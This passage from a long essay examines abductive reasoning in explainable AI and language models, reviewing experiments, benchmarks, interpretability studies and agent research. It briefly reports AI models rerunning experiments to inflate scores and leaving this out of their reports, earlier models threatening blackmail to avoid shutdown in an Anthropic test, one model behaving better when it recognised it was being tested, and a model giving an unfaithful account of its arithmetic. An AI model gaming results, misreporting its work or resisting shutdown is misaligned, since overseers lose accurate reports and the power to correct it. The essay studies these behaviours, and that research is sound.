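Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, applies Miller's idea to tools that include language models. Koon wants such tools to be "pre-conclusive", helping people while they are still reasoning and leaving the conclusion to them. For example, a reader could ask a chatbot to apply critical-thinking techniques to a news article and get a list of possible fallacies and biases. Koon points out that the chatbot would not be telling the reader what is true, but a list of fallacies can influence a reader as much as a verdict can. Koon argues for the approach but does not test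 experimentally whether it works.

### Weight of evidence

An evaluative tool needs some way to calculate how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. One measure is *weight of evidence*, which the statistician I. J. Good developed and David Alvarez Melis and colleagues applied to explaining AI. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is:

weight = log (probability of x if h is true ÷ probability of x if h is false)

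A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. The measure comes from Bayes's theorem. If the odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, then:

log of the new odds = log of the old odds + weight

The applicant's friend can calculate these weights for the three hypotheses about the bank's lending rule. The evidence is that the bank refused an applicant with a high income, high debt and a temporary job. To find how likely this refusal would be if a hypothesis were false, the friend averages the refusal's likelihood under the other two, in proportion to their prior probabilities. For the mixed rule, the result is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.18.

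| Hypothesis | Probability of refusal if true | Probability of refusal if false | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 0.05 | 0.77 | −2.7 |
| Mixed rule | 0.95 | 0.18 | +1.7 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.39 | +0.3 |

The refusal counts strongly against income alone, strongly for the mixed rule, and hardly at all for age. But these weights depend on which hypotheses are being compared. If the friend had never thought of the mixed rule, the only alternative to age would be income alone, and the weight in favour of age would rise from 0.3 to 2.3. A tool that displayed this figure would make a false hypothesis look well supported just because the true one was missing.

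The tool can add up the weights of several pieces of evidence, as long as they are independent of one another. If older houses also tend to be worse built, for instance, adding the weights for age and construction would count some of the same evidence twice. People can also judge that some evidence matters less than its weight suggests. In an example from *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), thick hair in a photograph of a skin lesion might have a large weight in the model, but a doctor should ignore it. The paper represents this by multiplying each weight by a number for its importance, which would be zero for the hair.

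### Guessing the price of a house

Le and colleagues used weight of evidence to test Miller's proposal. They asked 302 people, recruited online, to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house: its construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. They then got one of three kinds of help:

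- The *recommendation* group saw the model's prediction and the weight of each fact for or against it.
- The *explanation-only* group saw the same weights, but not the prediction or which price they referred to.
- The *hypothesis* group saw the weights for all three prices, but no prediction.

Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers scored these answers with the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It averages the squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong.

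| Average for each group | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance (agreed when the model was wrong) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance (disagreed when the model was right) | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis group had significantly better Brier scores than both of the others, and took about as long. The improvement was small, though, and no group did very well. Someone who always gave their chosen answer a 50% probability would have scored 0.25 however often they were right, and every group's average was worse than that.

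The figures for reliance are more impressive. The recommendation group agreed with the model 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a difference of 8 percentage points. The difference was 5 points for the explanation-only group and 22 points for the hypothesis group. So the hypothesis group, who saw evidence for every price, agreed with the model less often but were better at telling when it was right, although neither they nor the explanation-only group could see its predictions.

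Whether this would improve decisions outside the experiment depends on the model's accuracy. Compared with the recommendation group, the hypothesis group did about 21 percentage points better when the model was wrong and about 7 points worse when it was right. If these rates stayed the same with other models, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right answer instead, showing the recommendation would produce more correct answers whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time. If only half of those people chose the right answer, the threshold would be about 61%. Many organisations would not use a model that was wrong as often as this one, but people might treat a better model differently.

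Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about the same amount in the explanation-only group, which did not see evidence for the other prices, as in the group that did. Showing that evidence reduced under-reliance, probably because it helped people make sense of the weights. Le and colleagues did not test a fourth group that saw both the prediction and the evidence for all three prices. Such a group might have used the model's good advice while following less of its bad advice, in which case there would be less reason to withhold recommendations.

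In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each answer in writing. The hypothesis group mentioned the model's evidence more than the other two groups on 10 of the 12 houses. Some people in this group noticed when two prices had about equal support, which a recommendation would have hidden. But everyone in the group chose "medium" for one house that had sold for a high price, where all the weights favoured "medium" and there were strong weights against "high". Someone can consider every hypothesis on the list and still go wrong if the evidence comes from a mistaken model.

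Miller also expected evaluative AI to give people more control. In the first experiment, the hypothesis group did not rate their sense of control significantly higher than the recommendation group. The two groups also reported similar trust in the tool and a similar wish to use it. Le and colleagues point out that participants tried only one version each, so they had nothing to compare it with. Either way, the result does not support the preference for Prudence in the informal vote.

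### Does the experiment test abduction?

None of the hypotheses compared in the house-price task is an explanation. A high price doesn't explain why a house is well built and, if anything, the good construction explains the price. In this respect the task resembles working out a flagpole's height from its shadow. Weight of evidence measures only how probable the facts are under each hypothesis, so it works the same way whether or not the hypothesis would explain them.

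Participants also got a complete list of three possible answers, so they didn't have to think of any. The results are therefore good evidence that it helps to show people how the facts bear on several hypotheses. They provide little evidence about whether it helps to ask which hypothesis would best explain the facts, and none about generating hypotheses, the part of abduction that most interested Peirce.

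Medical diagnosis is a better test, because a disease does explain its symptoms. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool for diagnosing skin lesions along the lines of Miller's sketch. A doctor uploads a photograph, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees which visual features count for and against it. The researchers trained the tool on a public collection of about 10,000 images and tested it on 140. They compared F1 scores, which are higher when there are fewer missed cases and false alarms. With the best of three image networks, the two versions of the tool averaged 80.6 and 79.5, compared with 80.3 for the original network, so producing the evidence reduced accuracy little or not at all. The researchers left an evaluation by doctors for later work, so these figures concern only the model. The results of the house-price experiment may not apply to doctors,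 who may use decision aids differently from laypeople.

The version that scored 80.6 finds visual features without human labels and displays them as "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, each with example images from the training set. The doctor has to guess what the examples have in common before deciding whether the feature matters. The tool is meant to support abduction about the patient, but this extra step requires the doctor to reason abductively about the tool as well. The other version uses names such as "regular pigmentation", but it can only report the 12 features its developers trained it to recognise.

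### Hypotheses about the AI itself

Lim's system and evaluative AI both mainly help people to explain the world. The murmur diagram is about the patient's heart, and the weights in the house-price experiment help people judge prices. Why a model gave a certain answer is a different question, and Miller separates the two lines of reasoning. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen's complaint was about answers to that second question, so neither design fully addresses their complaint.

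However, Miller's approach could be adapted so that a user states a hypothesis about the model and the tool looks for evidence for and against it. Suppose the first refused applicant suspects that the bank never lends to temporary workers. A solver like those that find AXps could search for an exception and report that an applicant with a high income, low debt and a temporary job would get a loan. The hypothesis would then be false, and the applicant could try another. The owner of the toaster picture could ask whether the towel caused the label "quill", and the tool could check the label with the towel removed, with a plain towel in its place, and with the original towel behind a kettle.

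In this design the tool tests the hypotheses, so it doesn't have to reason abductively, and the user does the kind of activity that Hoffman and colleagues recommend. Such a tool would be easiest to build for models with a few meaningful inputs. A solver can check every possible loan applicant, but a tool can try only a small sample of the possible pictures of toasters, and a hypothesis that passes every test might still fail on the next picture.

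The design also depends on the user to think of the right hypothesis. The applicant who worries about temporary work might soon test income, but the owner of the toaster picture may never suspect a faint texture in the background. A machine could suggest hypotheses the user wouldn't think of, but the user might fixate on them, as Miller fears people do with recommendations. An experiment could measure both effects by having some participants propose their own hypotheses about a model and giving others suggestions from a machine. Both groups would use the same tool to test the hypotheses. Some of the suggestions would have to be wrong so that participants could reject them, a chance the medical students in Lim's study never had.

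## Whether language models reason abductively

When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a language model might answer that the battery could be weak or the engine oil too thick, and that the battery is the more likely cause. This looks like inference to the best explanation. Ding and colleagues write in *Understanding emergence in complex systems using abductive AI* (2025) that AI has made abductive reasoning computationally feasible. Floridi, Morley and colleagues use the car example in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) to argue that such answers only look abductive. Their claim is about explanations of facts in the world, and a model that explains its own behaviour raises further problems.

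### The argument for a mere appearance

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from patterns in its training data.
2. Nothing connects its words to the world, since it has no perception and no notion of truth beyond what it absorbed from text.
3. It proposes explanations but does not test them.
4. People wrote the training text, and they often set out some evidence and then gave an explanation for it.
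5. So the model's output has the form of abduction, although the model performs none.

On this account, when a model outputs that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, it is producing the most likely continuation of the sentence, without consulting any knowledge of the Moon landing. The same process produces an explanation even when the evidence doesn't justify one. Floridi and colleagues call this "over-abduction" and contrast it with a person saying they need more information.

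The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Developers train the network to predict text, and it could get better at that task in many ways. For example, working out who committed the murder in a detective story would help it predict the murderer's name at the end. Anthropic says models learn their own strategies during training. Developers also train models with rewards for particular kinds of answer, which is how OpenAI's models came to write about goblins.

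### Five objections

In three of the five objections that Floridi and colleagues consider, critics accuse them of being too generous to the models. One objection is that models don't infer anything, so comparing them with people who reason abductively is misguided. Floridi and colleagues reply that their analogy is between outputs, and that the resemblance is systematic because the models learned from human explanations. Another objection is that abduction requires common sense about causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues answer that language is full of causal knowledge, so a model trained on many descriptions of fire causing smoke can name fire as a possible cause of smoke without having seen either. The third objection is that models' answers are often incoherent. They accept this for small or badly prompted models, but think that greater scale and more training data have made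 the best ones much more coherent.

Others object that models sometimes outperform humans on reasoning tasks. Floridi and colleagues compare such a model to a student who has studied many worked examples and can solve new problems in the same format, but may fail if the format changes slightly. The comparison is a good reason to distrust high scores on familiar problems. It is also a prediction, so a model that solves problems with no published solution is evidence against it.

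The remaining objection is that the argument covers only models that work by predicting tokens. Floridi and colleagues reply that GPT-5.1, the newest GPT model at the time, still worked this way, because its hidden reasoning before answering also consisted of tokens. They add that if developers built an "abduction engine" into a future model, this would only confirm that models need one. This second reply makes their claim very hard to refute, because any success with added components counts in its favour. Astronomers needed telescopes to test whether Neptune existed, but they were still testing a hypothesis. It is reasonable to ask both what a model can do alone and what a system containing it can do, and the answers may differ.

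"Reasoning abductively" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the output fits an abductive pattern, that the model compares hypotheses internally, or that the system tests and revises its hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues accept that the output fits the pattern but deny that the other two are true of language models.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Benchmarks of abductive reasoning mostly measure what models output. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) puts 27 existing datasets into a common format and tests eight language models of various sizes. In some tasks the model chooses between explanations, and in others it writes one.

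In the ART dataset, a model gets two observations and has to explain what happened in between. If someone left a window open and later found the carpet wet, a good explanation would be that it rained. Models scored 84.5% on average when choosing the better of two explanations, but only 38.2% when writing their own. On e-CARE, a dataset about causes, the corresponding averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

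Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. This is probably true, but the difference is smaller than the scores suggest. Guessing between two options is right half the time, whereas a guessed written answer is almost always wrong. Another language model marked the written answers by comparing them with a reference explanation, so the answer that somebody had knocked over a bucket might have got no credit, although that would explain the wet carpet too.

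Choosing a short explanation may not take much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and probabilities without writing text. It scored 88.0% on e-CARE, better than almost all the language models. On long detective stories with many clues, it scored 36.0%, while the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 73.3%. High scores on short items are therefore weak evidence that a system can weigh many clues. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers on abduction in language models, likewise warns that higher accuracy does not necessarily imply genuine explanatory inference.

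The models did worst when the evidence arrived in stages. In one task, they received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and, after each turn, named the group they thought was behind a cyberattack. The answer never changed in 78.5% of the 400 attempts, and the final answer was right only about 20% of the time. The published figures imply that the model gave the same wrong answer throughout in at least 60% of attempts. Only seven attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

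These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and for the tasks with several turns Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it where they couldn't switch it off. The result shows how firmly a model can stick to its first hypothesis with little or no built-in reasoning. A model that reasons at length before each answer might do better.

### Rival hypotheses inside a network

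A model could give the right answer without comparing possible explanations, so researchers have examined models' internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) stud ​ies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, handled a medical case. The patient was pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, raised blood pressure and signs of a liver problem. The model had to suggest another symptom to ask about.

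The researchers found activity inside the model that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and weaker activity that represented diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The pre-eclampsia activity triggered activity for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia activity, the most likely answer became loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

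So the model represented two rival diagnoses at once, and the leading one determined what it would ask. When that diagnosis was removed, the other determined the question instead. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing like a comparison of hypotheses happens inside the model. But it is one fairly standard case, and the symptoms and diseases must have appeared together many times in the training data. The experiment doesn't show whether pre-eclampsia was the leading diagnosis because it would explain the symptoms better or because it had the strongest associations with them. The two usually coincide in textbook cases, for doctors as well as for models.

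*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses artificial processes to avoid familiar associations. Each process moves between hidden states and prints symbols according to its current state. The model is given only the symbols. A perfect observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol by Bayes's theorem.

Tracking these probabilities can require more than predicting the next symbol. Suppose a machine is in one of two states. In both, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is always 0 in one state and always 1 in the other. A model that kept only its next-symbol prediction would lose the distinction between the states. The researchers fitted simple formulas, called probes, to estimate the probabilities from the activity inside ordinary language models. In theory, the probabilities contain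 more information than next-symbol predictions for some processes but not others. Across 40 processes, the probes recovered more of this extra information where theory predicted more, and none for a process where theory predicted none.

This undermines the argument that because a model predicts the next token, it represents nothing else. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use everything a probe can find. The models had also processed at least 15,000 symbols before the researchers took their measurements, which is far more evidence than most puzzles provide. A hidden state is also a much simpler hypothesis than an explanation of a patient's illness.

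Floridi and colleagues also say that models have no beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer what a model would have to believe for its outputs to make sense, then check how well that belief predicts its other outputs. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the predictions tend to be better for more capable models. This doesn't settle whether a model believes things as a person does, but comparing hypotheses requires only some state that favours one hypothesis over another and changes with the evidence.

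### Agents that run tests

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or ordering a simulated experiment, and see the results. Agents can therefore test hypotheses, though they may not do so well. If the third premise means that they cannot test anything, it is false of them.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. Some tasks only required carrying out a procedure, while others required forming and testing hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution. A language model labelled each of the agents' written steps as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and the researchers counted the patterns.

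| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Formed a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Obtained a result and then ignored it | 68% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents reason abductively but mostly don't test or revise the resulting hypotheses, which Peirce would call suspicions. Ignoring a result may sometimes be harmless, since an agent following a fixed procedure doesn't need to reconsider after every step. But agents ignored results in 60% of runs even in the tasks that depended on hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date.

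The labels also depend on what the agent writes down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how the results had changed its beliefs. It may have revised its beliefs without recording the change. The researchers then required agents to state a degree of belief in each hypothesis and to link every change to a particular piece of evidence. These agents completed the full cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, and their final verdicts depended more on the evidence than on their initial guesses.

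Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with questions about gene activity in single cells. They removed the evidence for the right answer from some versions of the data files and changed it in others to point to a different answer. Agents built on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time without any data, so they already knew most of the answers or could guess them.

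One agent had to say which gene identifies a certain type of cell, using data from which the researchers had deleted that gene. It noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the data pointed to a different answer, the agents gave that answer in only 61% of runs. Zhang and Li found that in 41% of cases an agent was right on the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed and also followed the evidence when it was reversed.

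A biologist who saw one file contradict the textbooks might reasonably suspect the file, but most of the agents that kept the textbook answer never mentioned a conflict. In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which left the evidence intact but made prior knowledge useless. The agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Evidently they could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had been interfering.

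The agents handled the evidence better when the problem looked less familiar, which is nearly the opposite of what Floridi and colleagues' comparison with the student would suggest. However, many of the questions were only about what the data showed, such as which cell type had the most activity of a certain gene. These questions tested whether agents respond to evidence, which abduction requires, but not whether they can find an explanation for it.

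### Ciphers that nobody had solved

Deciphering is a better example of abduction. The surprising fact is a string of apparently meaningless symbols, and the hypothesis is that someone produced it by encrypting a particular message with a particular key. If that were true, the string would be unsurprising.

An AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), describes an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Nobody had deciphered its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters in more than 200 years. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in six hours. The letter described the positions of French and allied troops. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had solved most of them since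 mid-September.

A First World War case shows how the guessing and checking can work. German radio operators used a cipher called ADFGVX, in which a keyword determines how the sender fills a six-by-six table with letters and digits. Each letter of the message becomes the pair of letters that marks its row and column. In an example from *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026), the keyword HOUSE turns PRINZ into FX GD DX FV VD. According to *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the model tried various keywords on an unsolved message, decoded it with one of them, and matched the contents to naval records from 1918.

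This decipherment has all three stages of Peirce's inquiry. Guessing a keyword is abduction, working out what the message would say if the guess were right is deduction, and comparing the result with German and with the naval records is a test. The records are particularly good evidence because nobody chose the keyword to fit them. If nobody had solved the cipher before, the model could not have found the solution in its training data. It must have drawn on what it had read about German, ciphers and the war, but human codebreakers also use such knowledge.

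Success with ciphers may not carry over to other kinds of explanation. A wrong key almost always produces nonsense, so bad hypotheses are quick to detect and the model can try a great many. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, thinks that models do best on problems whose proposed solutions can be clearly proven or disproven. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. People also did some of the checking. Church spent several evenings on the Napoleonic letter and then asked Tomokiyo to verify the solution.

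### A discovery the models could not repeat

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a task in which bad hypotheses were much harder to recognise. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a better way of training language models. Human researchers had recently published one, SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

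GPT-5.6 Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. After allowing for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and most of the method seemed to come from existing work. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If such a method does no better than the existing one on average, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

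According to their records, both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. This violates Peirce's rules of 1878, which require an investigator to record failures as honestly as successes.

The task was to invent a method, so it was only partly a test of explanation, but improving a training method requires forming ideas about why the current one falls short and dropping the ideas that fail. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar trouble in another experiment. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and then never fundamentally changed their approach. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their findings.

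Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training still did not match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Giving up a hypothesis after bad results is usually right, but here the hypothesis was correct and the experiments were presumably at fault.

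### Which premises survive

Floridi and colleagues allow that other systems can supply some of what a model lacks, so the evidence about agents doesn't contradict everything they say. The premise about predicting tokens is still true of a system that uses tools and checks its work, but it doesn't show that the system isn't reasoning abductively, just as a description of a person's nerve cells wouldn't show that the person isn't.

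The premise about grounding still partly holds. Tools don't give a model a body or senses, but how much this matters depends on the problem. Everything GPT-6 Astra had to explain about the 1809 letter was on the page. A system that diagnoses patients has only what someone chose to measure or record, which may not include that the patient looks frightened. Zhang and Li's results also show that giving a system access to data doesn't guarantee that its answer will depend on the data.

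The models in the cipher work, like many other agents, do test what they propose. A weaker criticism can still be defended, that agents often test badly and are least reliable when tests are resource-intensive or noisy and when a wrong hypothesis can still get a good score. The charge of "over-abduction" can also be defended, although the problem is partly caused by how people ask. After the evidence for an answer had disappeared, agents gave that answer less than half as often when Zhang and Li let them say that the data were insufficient.

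Floridi and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanation like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster. That is sensible for a chatbot's answer to the question about the car, but the deciphered letter deserves more trust because anyone can apply the proposed key and see whether the message makes sense.

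## Reasons, and a system's own account of them

A model's account of its own behaviour is harder to check than a proposed key to an encrypted letter, which anyone can try, because most readers can't see the process the account describes. The kind of claim being made can also be unclear. When the bank's language model writes that temporary work makes repayment uncertain, the sentence could be a defence of the refusal, a statement of what the model took into account, or a claim about what caused the output.

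### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three things people call reasons. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an act and so helps justify it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the agent took to favour the act and acted on. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains the act, including facts the agent never considered.

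In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the murder. The consideration he acts on is her supposed infidelity, but she was faithful, so many philosophers would say that this consideration can't explain anything. His belief that she was unfaithful does explain the murder. His jealousy explains it too, although "I am jealous" is not the consideration he acts on.

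One fact can also be a reason of more than one kind. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is then both a good reason for the tax and the government's reason for introducing it. But if the ministers acted only because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the effect on obesity would still favour the tax, and they could cite that effect in its defence while misleading everyone about why they introduced it.

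Normative reasons can apply to an AI system's decisions whatever goes on inside it. If temporary workers with high debt often fail to repay, the bank has a reason to refuse them, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Explanatory reasons also apply, since every output has causes. Motivating reasons are harder to attribute to an AI system. The toy lending program has none, because it applies a rule without taking anything to count for or against a loan.

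Language models are a less clear case. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activity patterns inside Claude, each linked to a word. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The content of the intermediate step determined the answer, as a premise does in a person's reasoning.

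If the thought that an applicant may not repay influenced a refusal in the same way, it would be reasonable to call that thought the model's motivating reason, in a limited sense. The model would have represented a consideration, treated it as counting against the loan and decided accordingly. It could do this without being conscious or caring about the bank.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and desires to a system without looking inside it. He distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, we predict behaviour from the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's material. From the *design stance*, we rely on what its parts are for, as when we predict a chainsaw's behaviour from a diagram. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent,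 work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Someone who assumes it wants to win and knows the rules can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to choose one of the best few. Tracing the electrons or the lines of code might give a better prediction, but would take far longer. In Dennett's view, if treating a system as having beliefs and desires makes it much easier to predict, we can say that it has them.

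Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses this idea to defend XAI against the complaint that its explanations are incomplete and don't match how systems work. He argues that for people who want to judge whether a decision was justified, an explanation is often good enough if it is given in terms of something like beliefs and desires, which keeps it short, and if it predicts the system's decisions much better than chance.

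Zerilli appeals to the way we treat human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, and nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains. A brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network, so Zerilli sees no reason to demand more when a network is used to do an official's job.

A short explanation can also be enough to expose a bad decision. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the background contained snow. Stated as a belief, this would be "snow in a picture indicates a wolf". Anyone who hears it can see that the classification was unjustified, without knowing any of the model's weights.

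Zerilli admits that the desires in these explanations add little. The most one could say of a program that scores prisoners for parole is that it wants to produce scores. He also accepts that some problems require a deeper explanation. One medical model linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the model "believes" asthma is a good sign wouldn't know how to interpret that belief.

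### Predicting a decision without finding its cause

Zerilli thinks that predictions verify explanations. He says that to know why a system acted, we have to know which factors were operative, and he equates these with the factors from which we could reliably predict the same outcome. But one of his own examples shows that a factor can be predictive without being operative. Suppose a parole program uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the program's scores accurately. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still considers it valuable because it would reflect a real pattern in the data.

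The pattern may matter a lot to someone investigating discrimination, but it is less useful to a person who wants to change or contest a decision. Suppose that almost all temporary workers in the bank's town rent their homes, and almost all permanent workers own theirs. The explanation "The bank distrusts tenants with high debt" would then predict the bank's decisions nearly as well as the true rule does. But a tenant who bought a house and kept the temporary job would gain nothing. On Woodward's account, renting doesn't explain the refusals, because changing it alone never changes a decision. Testing the explanation's predictions would reveal the mistake only if the tests included the few temporary workers who own homes or the few permanent workers who rent.

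Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives. This is fair for a parole program, but language models can behave well for reasons that an observer would not guess. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some earlier models had threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

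The model did not threaten blackmail in the original test, and this seems to have depended partly on its recognising that the situation was staged. While it read the emails, patterns linked to "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail, though switching them off may have had other effects too. From the intentional stance, the obvious explanation is that the model didn't want to harm anyone. That explanation fitted everything the model had done in the original test, but it would probably have failed in a situation that seemed real.

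### How people find their own reasons

We can ask a person for their reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that the answers are often much less informative than they seem. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

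An older experiment by Norman Maier had a similar result. People had to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. Maier waited until they were stuck and then casually set one cord moving. Within 45 seconds of this, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew was useless as a hint. All of them said it had helped and denied that the moving cord had.

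Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons usually judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than recalling how they made it. They base this judgment on theories they share with the people around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just be applying a general theory about why people enjoy parties. Such answers are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

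Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a woman's long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The versions differed in five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such facts would influence them.

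The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did people who had read nothing. For the other ratings, both groups had much the same wrong ideas. However, each correlation covers only five facts, and critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

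*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might correctly report having compared the weave of the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best. In the terms used above, the better weave would be the shopper's motivating reason, and the pair's position would be a cause of the choice but not a reason for it. The stockings were identical, so the better weave was imaginary, like Desdemona's affair, but people can act on false beliefs. This defence works only if the shoppers compared the weave before choosing, and the experiment can't show whether they did.

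If Nisbett and Wilson are right, explaining oneself is often a kind of abduction. The person starts from their own choice and looks for a cause that would make it unsurprising. They may just repeat the first familiar answer without considering others. Either way, they have hardly any evidence that an observer lacks. We can therefore test whether someone has better access to their own reasons by comparing their explanations with those of a well-informed outsider.

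### A model that claims to carry the one

Like the people in the stocking experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an explanation that did not match how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that it added 36 and 59 by two routes, one estimating a sum near 92 and the other finding the last digit, 5, and then combined the results. When asked to explain, it described the schoolbook method. The researchers also traced the calculation in the longer conversation that included their request for an explanation and found the same two routes, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

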